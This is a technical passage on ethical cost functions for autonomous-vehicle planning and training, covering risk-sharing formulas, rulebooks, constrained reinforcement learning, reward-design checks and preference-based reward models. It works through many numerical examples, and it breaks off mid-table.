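It uses the largest product instead of the sum, because the chances of hitting a cyclist in 1.0 seconds and in 1.1 seconds mostly describe the same crash. But the maximum doesn't reflect how long a danger lasts, so driving beside a cyclist at a steady risk of 0.01 gets the same score whether it lasts half a second or four seconds. EthicAR, a later system that trains a driving policy, reuses these harm and risk formulas.

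### Sorting the paths before comparing them

The lowest of the four levels holds paths that the car physically cannot drive. The next holds paths with a predicted collision, and the third holds paths whose risk exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk*, $R_{\max}$. The top level holds the valid paths. The planner always chooses from the highest level that contains a path. For example, if overtaking two cyclists would exceed $R_{\max}$, the car stays behind them however much time it loses, because following them is a valid path.

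$R_{\max}$ can't be zero, since a car that accepted no risk would never move. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value. They argue that speed limits already set one implicitly by trading risk against traffic flow, and that the safety of human drivers gives a first indication, though the public will probably expect self-driving cars to be much safer.

While at least one valid path exists, the planner adds costs for comfort and progress (which the paper calls mobility) to the risk cost:

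$$J_{\text{total}}=J_{\text{risk}}+J_{\text{comfort}}+J_{\text{mobility}}$$

When no valid path remains, the planner uses $J_{\text{risk}}$ alone. Suppose braking hard leaves a risk cost of 0.10 and adds 0.08 for discomfort, while braking gently leaves 0.15 and adds 0.01. The full sum is lower for gentle braking, 0.16 against 0.18, so the planner would expose somebody to more danger to make the stop smoother. Without the comfort cost, it would choose hard braking. Losing the last valid path therefore triggers a change in what the planner minimises, but not in which component controls the car.

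### Dividing the risk among people

The risk cost combines four terms, each of which expresses a different idea of fairness among the $n$ road users in the scene:

- *Total risk* (the paper calls it the Bayes principle) is the average risk, $J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$.
- *Equality* is the average gap between the risks of any two road users, $J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert$.
- *Worst case* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is, $J_M=(\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$. The exponent $\gamma$ is at least 1 and shrinks the term, because $H$ lies between 0 and 1. It has nothing to do with the discount factor in reinforcement learning.
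- *Responsibility* is a discount for road users who created the danger, $J_R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_iR_i$, where $r_i$ is 0 for someone who did nothing to cause it and always stays below 1.

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

The weights $w$ set how much each idea counts. The 2022 preprint prints $J_R$ without dividing by $n$, which can't be what the researchers intended. With two road users and $r=0.6$ for one of them, total risk and responsibility together would then lower a path's cost as it became more dangerous for that person, which must never happen according to the paper.

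Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), illustrates the problem with a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Path A keeps well away from the truck, and path B moves towards it to give the cyclist more room. The risks used here are invented and far higher than in ordinary traffic. To keep the sums simple, this example leaves out the worst case, responsibility, comfort and progress.

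| | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total risk $J_B$ | Equality $J_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.040 | 0.04 |
| Path B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.01 |

Path A has the lower total risk, but path B divides the risk more evenly. The cost of A is $0.040w_B+0.04w_E$ and the cost of B is $0.045w_B+0.01w_E$. B therefore has the lower cost when $0.03w_E$ exceeds $0.005w_B$, that is, when the equality weight is more than one sixth of the total-risk weight. With both weights set to 1, B has a cost of 0.055 and A has a cost of 0.080. A developer who cared only about total risk would choose path A.

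Now suppose the cyclist has swerved out of a cycle lane without right of way, and $r=0.5$. Half of her risk drops out of the total, which falls to 0.025 for A and 0.035 for B. The equality weight must now exceed one third of the total-risk weight before the car gives her the extra room, so her mistake reduces her protection, which it would not do under Gerdes's duty of care.

The planner assigns responsibility mostly by geometry. It works out the area that each road user could both physically and legally reach, and treats a collision outside that area as that road user's responsibility. It also gives every motor vehicle a small $r$, regardless of its behaviour, because its mass makes it dangerous. One aim is to deter pedestrians from relying on the car to stop when they step out. But Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running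 for his life, though the two are morally different.

The equality term can also favour a path that makes somebody worse off without helping anyone. Suppose path C gives both the passenger and the cyclist a risk of 0.06. The cyclist is no safer than on path A and the passenger is in three times as much danger, but the gap between them is zero. If only total risk and equality count, C has a lower cost than A when the equality weight is more than half the total-risk weight, as it is when the two weights are equal. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A developer could address it by discarding any path that raises someone's risk without lowering anyone else's, compared with another available path.

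Because $J_B$ is an average, raising one cyclist's risk by 0.06 raises $J_B$ by 0.03 in a scene with two road users but by only 0.003 with twenty. The costs for comfort and progress don't shrink in the same way, so each person's safety counts for less against the passenger's time on a busy street. Geisslinger and colleagues divide by $n$ to keep the terms in the same range in every scene. The worst-case term and $R_{\max}$ don't depend on how many people are present, so they matter more in a crowd.

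### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and their scenario library also included some that people had written to be dangerous. The researchers weighted the ethical terms equally and compared their planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk.

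Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The planners that took account of risk lowered it for everybody. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, but put other road users at much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Their risk fell by more than the car's rose, though it was still higher than the car's because a collision injures them more.

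This improvement is partly a result of the method, because the researchers measured risk with the same model that the planner uses to minimise it. The simulated crashes are a better test. The researchers say these essentially confirmed the result, but they also report that total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which they attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The simulations support the claim that the cost shifts estimated risk as intended, but they are weak evidence that it would prevent injuries to people outside the car. The researchers also left the responsibility term out of the test, because the other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did.

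Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car that cuts in from a truck's blind spot may have calculated that it has enough room, but the truck driver doesn't know the car is coming. They also say the planner ignores differences in how severely a crash affects each party. The second criticism seems mistaken, because the planner's harm formula gives the lighter party a larger change of velocity and uses separate coefficients for pedestrians and cyclists.

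To test the first point, Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that also estimates how well other road users can predict the car. They ran it in 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with a planner that minimised only the car's own risk, a planner that balanced the car's point of view with that of other road users reduced the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. At one junction, the balanced planner stopped to let an approaching vehicle pass, while the other turned in front of it. A third planner, which considered only the other road users' point of view, had the highest overall risk because it put the car in greater danger.

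These results support considering what other drivers can see, but they don't show that the balanced planner is better than the Munich one, because the comparison didn't include it. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because almost no models can estimate it yet.

### Ranking instead of weighing

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one term can make up for a loss on any other. Some engineers prefer a strict order of priority, which prevents this. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the one used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A *rulebook* is a ranked set of rules, each a function that scores how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there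 is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better.

If the rules are ranked in a single order from most to least important, the ranking is *lexicographic*. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked against each other, or give them the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum.

Ranking the rules can settle the earlier case of the slow cyclist and the solid centre line. If clearance ranks above staying in lane, the car crosses the line to leave plenty of room, but if the order is reversed, it may squeeze past inside its lane. Censi and colleagues got the same two behaviours from their planner when it had to pass a stationary vehicle.

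Another test involved an unavoidable crash. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it at 1 metre per second. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and can brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took strict priority over avoiding those that would be somebody else's, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was travelling the wrong way. This avoided an at-fault collision but made the impact faster, at about 15 km/h by simple arithmetic.

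A strict order can also accept a large loss for a tiny gain. Take a lexicographic planner that minimises the cyclist's risk first and the passenger's second:

| | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk $J_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path D | 0.0400 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Path E | 0.0399 | 0.50 | 0.270 |

The planner chooses E, which multiplies the passenger's risk by ten to reduce the cyclist's risk by 0.0001. That reduction is probably smaller than the error in the estimate. A planner that used a weighted sum with any reasonable weights would choose D.

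But a weighted sum will also trade safety for things that matter much less. Suppose overtaking now raises the cyclist's risk from 0.01 to 0.03 and saves the passenger 20 seconds, and each second of delay adds 0.001 to the sum. Total risk rises by 0.01 and the delay penalty falls by 0.02, so the car overtakes. A car that always ranked safety above delay would wait, but it would also wait twenty minutes to reduce the cyclist's risk by a millionth, which few people would want either.

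Thresholds can prevent some of this. Censi and colleagues' clearance rule gives a violation of zero once the car is far enough away, so extra distance doesn't improve the score. If a rule counts only the cyclist's risk above 0.05, paths D and E both comply, and the car chooses D because of the passenger's risk. But the problem remains at the threshold, where the difference between 0.0500 and 0.0501 can still outweigh everything further down the list.

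The Munich planner uses both approaches, ranking the validity levels strictly and weighing costs within each level, so it can make a similar mistake. Because it ranks paths with a predicted collision below paths with excessive risk, it would choose to pass dangerously close to a cyclist at 50 km/h rather than scrape an empty parked van at walking pace, as long as it predicted no contact with the cyclist.

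Weights can also imitate a ranking. If the lower-ranked costs together can never exceed 1, and differences smaller than 0.001 on the top rule don't matter, then any weight above 1,000 on the top rule produces the strict order. No finite weight is large enough if even the smallest differences matter. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) converts fully ranked rules into a single cost, which lets a planner use ordinary optimisation methods. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) instead plans with ranked rules written in a formal language for events over time.

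### Who chooses the weights

The choice between paths A and B depended on whether the equality weight was above or below one sixth of the total-risk weight. Whoever sets the equality weight decides how much danger the cyclist bears for the passenger's benefit, and that decision is easy to overlook in a line of code. Equal weights are not neutral, because the terms have different scales. If a collision has a probability of 0.01 and a harm of 0.5, its risk is 0.005. But the worst-case term ignores probability, so with $\gamma=1$ it is 0.5, a hundred times larger. Raising $\gamma$ to about 7.6 would bring the term down to 0.005, so an engineer who adjusts $\gamma$ is also making a moral choice.

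Geisslinger and colleagues accept that the weights are a social choice. They presented equal weights only as an example and left the real values to public agreement, and Geisslinger's thesis later derives a set from an experiment with participants. The formula at least makes the choice visible, because a regulator can change a weight and see which paths change. Nobody can do that with the habits a policy has learned by imitation. The researchers also suggest that countries or even individuals might want different weights. Leaving the weights to individual buyers seems unwise, because the cyclist would have no say and the people Bonnefon and colleagues surveyed wanted other people's cars to minimise deaths but preferred to buy one that protected its passengers.

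Censi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rankings. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering Massachusetts or Singapore completely would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They want national or global regulation, rather than engineers, to settle the most important priorities after public debate. Rankings probably suit such a debate better than weights, since a parliament can discuss whether clearance matters more than staying in lane but would struggle to discuss whether $w_E$ should be 0.2. It would still have to choose numbers for the thresholds.

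A related objection, which Tolksdorf and colleagues attribute to Kirchmair and Paulo's *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), is that the Munich algorithm takes some of its principles out of context and that its principles can directly oppose one another. They can, as paths A and B show, but that is why the algorithm weights them, and Geisslinger and colleagues never claimed that one principle was enough. The objection about context is harder to answer. The worst-case term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and it isn't obvious that it should also decide where a car drives within its lane.

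### When the predictions are wrong

Every risk in these formulas depends on a prediction. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the Munich planner's prediction network in their own work and report that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments. When it predicted an impossible acceleration, they switched to a simpler model that assumes constant speed and a constant rate of turn.

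Overconfident predictions can make a car greatly underestimate a danger. Suppose a car plans to pass a cyclist one metre away, and will hit her if she moves further than that towards it. If her predicted sideways movement has a standard deviation of 0.6 metres, the probability of a collision is about 4.8%. If an overconfident network halves the standard deviation to 0.3 metres, the calculated probability falls to about 0.04%. With a harm of 0.3, the calculated risk falls from 0.014 to 0.0001. If $R_{\max}$ were 0.01, the car would be allowed to make a pass that the correct prediction would have ruled out.

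Geisslinger and colleagues reply that engineers should make a start even though no model will ever be perfect. They also acknowledge that their risk estimates leave out errors in detecting other road users and in controlling the car. Their reply is partly convincing, because every planner relies on predictions, even one that doesn't calculate risk. Rankings also depend on predictions, and a strict ranking is more sensitive to small errors because a difference of 0.0001 can decide which manoeuvre the car chooses.

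Prediction errors matter more when they affect only one group of road users. If the network underestimates every probability by the same factor, the total-risk and equality terms shrink together and the choice between paths A and B stays the same, although more paths will pass under $R_{\max}$ and safety will count for less against comfort and progress. If the network is overconfident only about cyclists, the planner will underestimate their risk and take paths that move danger onto them, even with a high equality weight. Developers can check for this by comparing predicted and actual movements separately for cyclists, pedestrians and cars.

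## Training the policy under an ethical cost

The Munich planner calculates the ethical cost of every candidate path while the car is moving. Engineers can also use such a cost earlier, in reinforcement learning, to train the driving policy to propose low-cost paths. The car then doesn't have to calculate ethical costs on the road, and the cost can shape routine behavior, such as how fast it passes parked cars. Engineers can either subtract the ethical cost from the reward or leave the reward unchanged and cap the cost.

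### A price or a cap

Let $J(\pi)$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ can expect on a trip, and $D(\pi)$ the ethical cost it can expect, added up over the trip in the same way. Subtracting the cost means training for

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)-\lambda D(\pi)$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed price, the number of points of reward that justify one more unit of ethical cost. Capping the cost gives *constrained reinforcement learning*:

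$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)\le\eta$$

The cap $\eta$ limits the cost of a whole trip, averaged over many trips, while the Munich planner's $R_{\max}$ limits the risk on each path.

Say a policy can treat a slow cyclist in three ways, with these invented scores:

| Behaviour | Reward | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past at once | 10 | 2.0 |
| Wait, then pass wide | 8 | 0.8 |
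| Stay behind | 5 | 0.2 |

If the ethical cost is subtracted from the reward with a weight of 1, squeezing past scores highest (8.0, against 7.2 for passing wide and 4.8 for staying behind). With a weight of 2, passing wide scores highest (6.4, against 6.0 for squeezing past and 4.6 for staying behind), and above 5 the car stays behind. The engineer has to find a suitable weight by trial, and it may stop working when somebody changes the reward. If a colleague doubles all the rewards to make the car less hesitant, a weight of 2 gives 16.0 for squeezing past and 14.4 for passing wide, so the car squeezes past again.

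With a cap, the training algorithm finds the price. The usual method turns the constrained problem into

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J(\pi)-\lambda\big(D(\pi)-\eta\big)$$

Here the weight $\lambda$ on the cost, known as the *Lagrange multiplier*, changes during training. It rises while the cost is over the cap and falls while the cost is under the cap, but $\lambda$ never goes below zero. With a cap of 1 in the example, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and the policy squeezes past, which exceeds the cap by 1. If each round of training adds half the excess to $\lambda$, it climbs in steps of 0.5 to 2.0, where passing wide becomes the better choice. The cost is now under the cap, so $\lambda$ falls until squeezing past scores higher again. It then hovers around 1.67, where the two behaviours have equal scores. If the colleague doubles the rewards, $\lambda$ hovers around 3.33 instead, without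 anyone retuning it.

A cap on the ethical cost also helps in post-training, where the penalty for departing from the reference policy can preserve a habit of squeezing past. Suppose that penalty takes 3 points off each of the two safer behaviours. A fixed weight of 2 on the ethical cost is then no longer enough to change what the car does, because squeezing past scores 6.0 and passing wide only 3.4. Under a cap, the weight keeps rising, and at about 4.2 the car starts to pass wide.

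But a cap gives the policy no reason to reduce its ethical cost below the limit. With a cap of 2.5, $\lambda$ would stay at zero and the car would squeeze past every cyclist, whereas a fixed positive $\lambda$ would penalize every unit of cost. Choosing the cap $\eta$ is therefore as much a moral decision as choosing $\lambda$.

### EthicAR

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used a cap to train the driving policy EthicAR at the Technical University of Dresden. Their ethical cost gives equal weight to the Munich planner's terms for total risk, equality and worst case, and leaves out its responsibility term. They also trained a "selfish" version whose cost counts only the risk to the car.

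EthicAR has two levels. The upper level, the learned policy, receives the positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. It outputs a position across the road, a speed, and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. The lower level is a conventional controller that fits a smooth curve to that target and steers and accelerates along it, so the policy doesn't have to learn how to turn the wheel. The policy doesn't receive the predicted movements that go into the ethical cost. Li and Okhrin think it learns to anticipate other vehicles anyway, because it has a memory of recent moments and was penalized in training when it failed to anticipate.

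Learning from the cost was difficult at first because the cost was usually close to zero, with occasional spikes. Reinforcement learning often stores past moments and replays a random sample, which would mostly contain uneventful driving. EthicAR replays a moment more often when the policy's forecast of its reward or cost was badly wrong. If 999 stored moments have an error of 0.1 and one near miss has an error of 5, the near miss can make up almost 5% of the replays instead of 0.1%. The method also gives more weight to whichever error, reward or cost, is larger at the time.

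Li and Okhrin trained each version on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings in six American cities, replayed in a simulator, and tested it on 75 others. This table gives the average risks in the tests, with their spreads:

| Training | Cap | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | none | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from reward | none | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
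| EthicAR, selfish | 1.0 | 0.119 ± 0.116 | 0.025 ± 0.011 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.75 | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.044 ± 0.023 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.6 | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 1.0 | 0.099 ± 0.076 | 0.031 ± 0.012 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.75 | 0.088 ± 0.088 | 0.031 ± 0.017 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.6 | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

Training with any of these costs greatly reduced the calculated risk to others. Simply subtracting the ethical cost from the reward produced almost three quarters of the reduction that EthicAR achieved at its strictest cap.

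The evidence for the cap itself is weaker. At the same strict cap, the risk to others was 0.165 for EthicAR without its special replay and 0.213 for a version without memory, so neither did better than subtraction. In training with a cap of 1.0, only the full version kept its cost under the cap, so putting a constraint in the objective doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will satisfy it. Li and Okhrin also report results for three caps but only one version of the subtraction method, and a heavier penalty might have narrowed the gap.

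The advantage of ethical over selfish training is uncertain too. At the strictest cap the difference was 0.028, and the spreads were more than twice as large. The selfish version's risk to others rose by 0.038 when the cap was tightened from 1.0 to 0.75, which suggests that chance variation in training can change these figures by more than 0.028. Li and Okhrin conclude that ethical driving is also safer for the car itself. That was true at two of the three caps, but at a cap of 1.0 the selfish car had the lower risk to itself.

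They suggest that the selfish car protects others indirectly, by driving more smoothly and cautiously. This is plausible for other vehicles, because colliding with one can hurt the people in the car. Pedestrians and cyclists should get less protection, since hitting one barely changes the car's speed and so adds little to a selfish cost. Their tables don't separate these groups.

#### The cyclist in the test scenes

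In one of the four scenes that Li and Okhrin describe in detail, the car followed a cyclist on a two-lane road with congested oncoming traffic. The car trained without an ethical cost began to overtake as soon as it had moved out of line with the cyclist, leaving very little room. The versions without special replay or without memory also made risky attempts to overtake. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, and its calculated risk to others never went above about 0.1. In another scene, a vehicle turned into the main road in front of the car. EthicAR slowed to let the vehicle in, although it had no duty to give way, while the car trained without an ethical cost crashed into the vehicle.

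These four scenes fit the averages, but the researchers selected them. The ethical cost can also understate the risk of passing close to a cyclist. EthicAR's formula sets the collision probability to zero unless the car's planned outline overlaps the other road user's most likely outline. In the earlier example of a car passing a cyclist one metre away, uncertainty about her movement gave a collision probability of 4.8%. EthicAR's formula would give zero, even at 30 centimetres. The worst-case term ignores probability, so it may register such a pass, but the total risk and equality terms can't.

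The formula can give a tiny probability even when the outlines overlap, because it depends on the distance between the two centres. If the centres are 2 metres apart along the length of the car and the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, it gives about 0.03%, although a crash is the most likely outcome. The figures in the table are therefore useful for comparing the versions, but not as estimates of the chance of injury.

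Another problem is how the experiments treat pedestrians and cyclists. Li and Okhrin used a neural network to predict where vehicles would go, but for pedestrians and cyclists they used the recorded paths with random noise added. The cost was therefore based on what people actually did, which a real car would have to predict. The recorded paths also do not respond to the car's behaviour. If a pedestrian stepped back from the kerb in the recording because a human driver kept rolling, she will step back for the new policy as well, and the cost will show little or no risk in rolling on. Training may then preserve a habit that an ethical cost ought to remove. Li and Okhrin name predictions for pedestrians and cyclists as their next step.

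Li and Okhrin (2025) revised the paper in November under the new title *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. The revised paper reports 25% to 45% fewer conflicts than comparison policies with matched success at the driving task, and comfort measures within 5%. The tests used two benchmarks and five random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices).

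### Checking how much risk the reward accepts

The version trained without an ethical cost lost points for every collision, yet it still put others at more than five times EthicAR's lowest risk. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight tests for finding mistakes in a reward function, and one of them helps to explain this result. It compares the risk that people would accept with the *indifference point*, the probability of a crash at which a risky choice and a safe one earn the same expected reward.

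EthicAR's reward gives 25 points for arriving and takes away 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Ignore the other terms for a moment, and count standing still as 0. If driving on leads to such a collision with probability $p$ and otherwise to arrival, it pays as long as

$$25(1-p)-15p>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p<\tfrac{25}{40}=62.5\%$$

No human driver would set off with a 60% chance of hitting somebody. The limit for a collision with another vehicle, which carries a penalty of only 10 points, is about 71%.

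The omitted terms make the problem worse, because the car earns up to 0.7 points per time step for keeping to a desired speed. If these steps last a tenth of a second, like the simulator's, the car earns more than 15 points in a little over two seconds at that speed. It would then score higher by driving off and hitting a pedestrian with certainty than by never moving.

A trained car won't hit everyone in its path, because it usually has better options than abandoning the trip, such as braking briefly and then continuing. But the reward determines how much danger the policy accepts in return for progress, and here it accepts far more than people would. To make the indifference point one in a million, the penalty would have to be about 25 million points. Penalties that large make learning unstable because a single crash outweighs millions of ordinary moments, so engineers have a practical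 reason to keep them small. An ethical cost with a cap avoids part of this problem. It penalises a dangerous approach before any crash happens, and its weight can increase during training until the cost exceeds the reward for progress.

Another check is whether the reward ranks outcomes as people would. EthicAR's reward subtracts 15 points for leaving the road, the same as for hitting a pedestrian. A car that swerves onto an empty grass verge to avoid a child therefore earns no more reward than one that hits the child, and only the ethical cost favours the swerve.

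Knox and colleagues also warn against *reward shaping*, which means rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving instead of the results of good driving. They found it in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed on reinforcement learning for driving. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another encouraged steering straight at all times. EthicAR's speed term has the same weakness. If the desired speed is 50 km/h, slowing to 40 past a row of parked cars loses 0.14 points per step, even though slowing down saved the pedestrian in the opening scene.

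### Averages and worst cases

A cap on expected cost can allow rare but severe harm. Suppose the cap is an average ethical cost of 1 per trip. A policy with a cost of 50 on one trip in every 100 and no cost on the others averages 0.5, so it meets the cap. A policy with a cost of 1.1 on every trip exceeds the cap, although its worst trip is far less harmful.

The three ways of treating a cyclist show a less dramatic version of this. Always passing wide has a cost of 0.8, which is 0.2 below the cap of 1. Because the cap limits only the average cost, the policy with the highest reward passes five cyclists in six wide and endangers the sixth by squeezing past, which brings the average to exactly 1.

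EthicAR's worst-case term doesn't prevent this, because the constraint averages that term over trips too. The special replay doesn't prevent it either, because it shows the policy rare moments more often but applies a correction that gives each replay less weight, so the policy still learns the true average.

Engineers can limit the worst cases directly, for instance by capping the probability that a trip's cost exceeds some level. They might allow a cost above 10 on no more than one trip in 1,000. The policy that had an event with a cost of 50 would fail this test. But the cap ignores how far a trip exceeds the level, so an event with a cost of 500 counts the same as one with a cost of 50.

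*Conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst trips (such as the worst 5%), does account for severity. In the example, the worst five trips out of 100 have costs of 50, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 10, so the policy fails a cap of 1. Even this measure can miss very rare events. If the event happens once in 100,000 trips, the worst 1% consists of 1,000 trips with an average cost of 0.05, so the policy passes. The cap would catch the event only if the average covered less than the worst 0.05% of trips. Training on 1,300 scenarios would be of little use, because an event this rare has only about a 1.3% chance of appearing among them. Engineers would have to create such events deliberately in simulation.

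All of these limits make the car more cautious, sometimes with only a small loss of reward. In the cyclist example, forbidding every close pass lowers the average reward from 8.33 to 8. *Deep CPT-RL* reports a similarly mild trade-off for a method based on cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh gains, losses and rare events. With the right settings, agents trained this way had bad outcomes less often than agents trained on expected reward, and their best outcomes were only slightly worse.

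Caution can also increase the total cost. A second policy might brake hard at every doubtful shadow and have a cost of 0.8 on each trip, mostly from jolting its passengers. It passes a cap of 1 on the worst 5% of trips, while the policy with the rare disaster fails. Yet over 100 trips its costs add up to 80, compared with 50 for the other policy. A developer who chooses the cautious policy prefers many small injuries to one grave one, even when the ethical cost rates the small injuries as worse in total. Many people would agree, but this preference comes from the choice of limit, not from the ethical cost. If the limit applied to the worst trip imaginable, however improbable, the car could never drive, because any moving car could kill somebody.

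## Training the policy on human comparisons

An ethical cost covers only the values that someone has written as a formula. Most people can tell a considerate yield from a pushy one when they see both, but few could say how early the car has to brake. Engineers can instead show people two manoeuvres, ask which is better, and train the driving policy on the answers.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this practical for neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from simulated robots and video games, and usually picked the better clip within five seconds. About an hour of these answers was enough to teach a car in a video game to drive with the flow of traffic, a goal nobody had to define in numbers. Clips of real driving would have to be longer, because a driver who waits four seconds behind a cyclist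 and then passes wide looks merely slow in the first two seconds.

### From choices to scores

Engineers usually use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that scores how acceptable a behaviour is. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to people's choices. If manoeuvre A has the score $r_A$ and manoeuvre B has the score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

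$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Chess ratings work similarly, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Noothigattu and colleagues' model of voters also has nearly the same form, but with a slightly different curve.

Suppose the reward model gives passing a cyclist wide a score of 2.0 and squeezing past a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the formula predicts that 82% of people will prefer the wide pass. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave the rater's choice, which is 0.20 if the rater chose the wide pass and 1.70 if the rater chose the close one. Training minimises the average loss, so if four in five raters prefer the wide pass, the best gap is $\log 4$, or about 1.39.

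Raters also make careless mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answered at random. Without that allowance, if a rater accidentally picks an option that the network scores 7 points below the other, the loss is 7, and the network may distort its other scores to reduce it. With the allowance, the loss is about 3. They also averaged several reward models and held back more than a third of the answers from each one to check that it could predict choices it had not seen.

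The size of the gap between two options' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much the choice matters. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a smooth lane change to a slightly jerky one, while only 60% would delay the passenger to avoid frightening a cyclist. The score gaps are 2.9 and 0.4. A policy trained on these scores gets about seven times as much reward for the smooth lane change as for sparing the cyclist, though most raters would probably say the cyclist matters more. Contested moral questions therefore tend to produce weaker training signals than matters of taste on which everyone agrees.

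The formula also uses only differences between scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that adding the same amount to every score in one situation changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. If every pair of clips begins with the pedestrian 12 metres ahead and the car at 50 km/h, raters' answers can show whether the car should brake or swerve, but not that it should have been travelling at 40 km/h. Raters can express that preference only if the clips begin before the car reaches the parked cars, or if the two clips start from different situations, as they generally did in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

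### How strongly the reference policy counts

Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning can train the driving policy to earn high scores. Engineers normally subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the frozen copy of the prior driving behaviour:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)\;-\;\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of manoeuvre $a$ under the new policy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is its probability under the reference policy. The second sum is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy puts more probability on manoeuvres that were rare under the reference policy. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the voters' weights in Noothigattu and colleagues' system.

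At the optimum, moving a little probability from one manoeuvre to another can't raise the total. That is true only if $r(a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$ has the same value for every manoeuvre. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) restates this result and notes that a strong penalty forces the learned policy to stay close to the reference.

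Take the scene with the pedestrian between the parked cars again, and suppose the cyclist is far enough behind that steering left would hurt nobody. The prior driving behaviour comes from drivers who almost always braked in their lane, so it gives swerving a probability of 0.001 and holding the lane 0.999. Swerving becomes equally likely when

$$0.001\,e^{\,r_{\text{swerve}}/\beta}=0.999\,e^{\,r_{\text{hold}}/\beta},\quad\text{that is,}\quad r_{\text{swerve}}-r_{\text{hold}}=\beta\log 999\approx 6.9\,\beta$$

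The Bradley-Terry formula lets us write this in terms of the raters' odds, which are 4 to 1 if four in five prefer the swerve. The policy's new odds of swerving are its old odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. The table shows the probability of swerving after training if the reward model matches the raters exactly and training reaches the optimum.

| Raters who prefer the swerve | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.2$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
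|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in three | 0.2% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 51% |
| Four in five | 0.4% | 1.6% | 51% | 99.9% |
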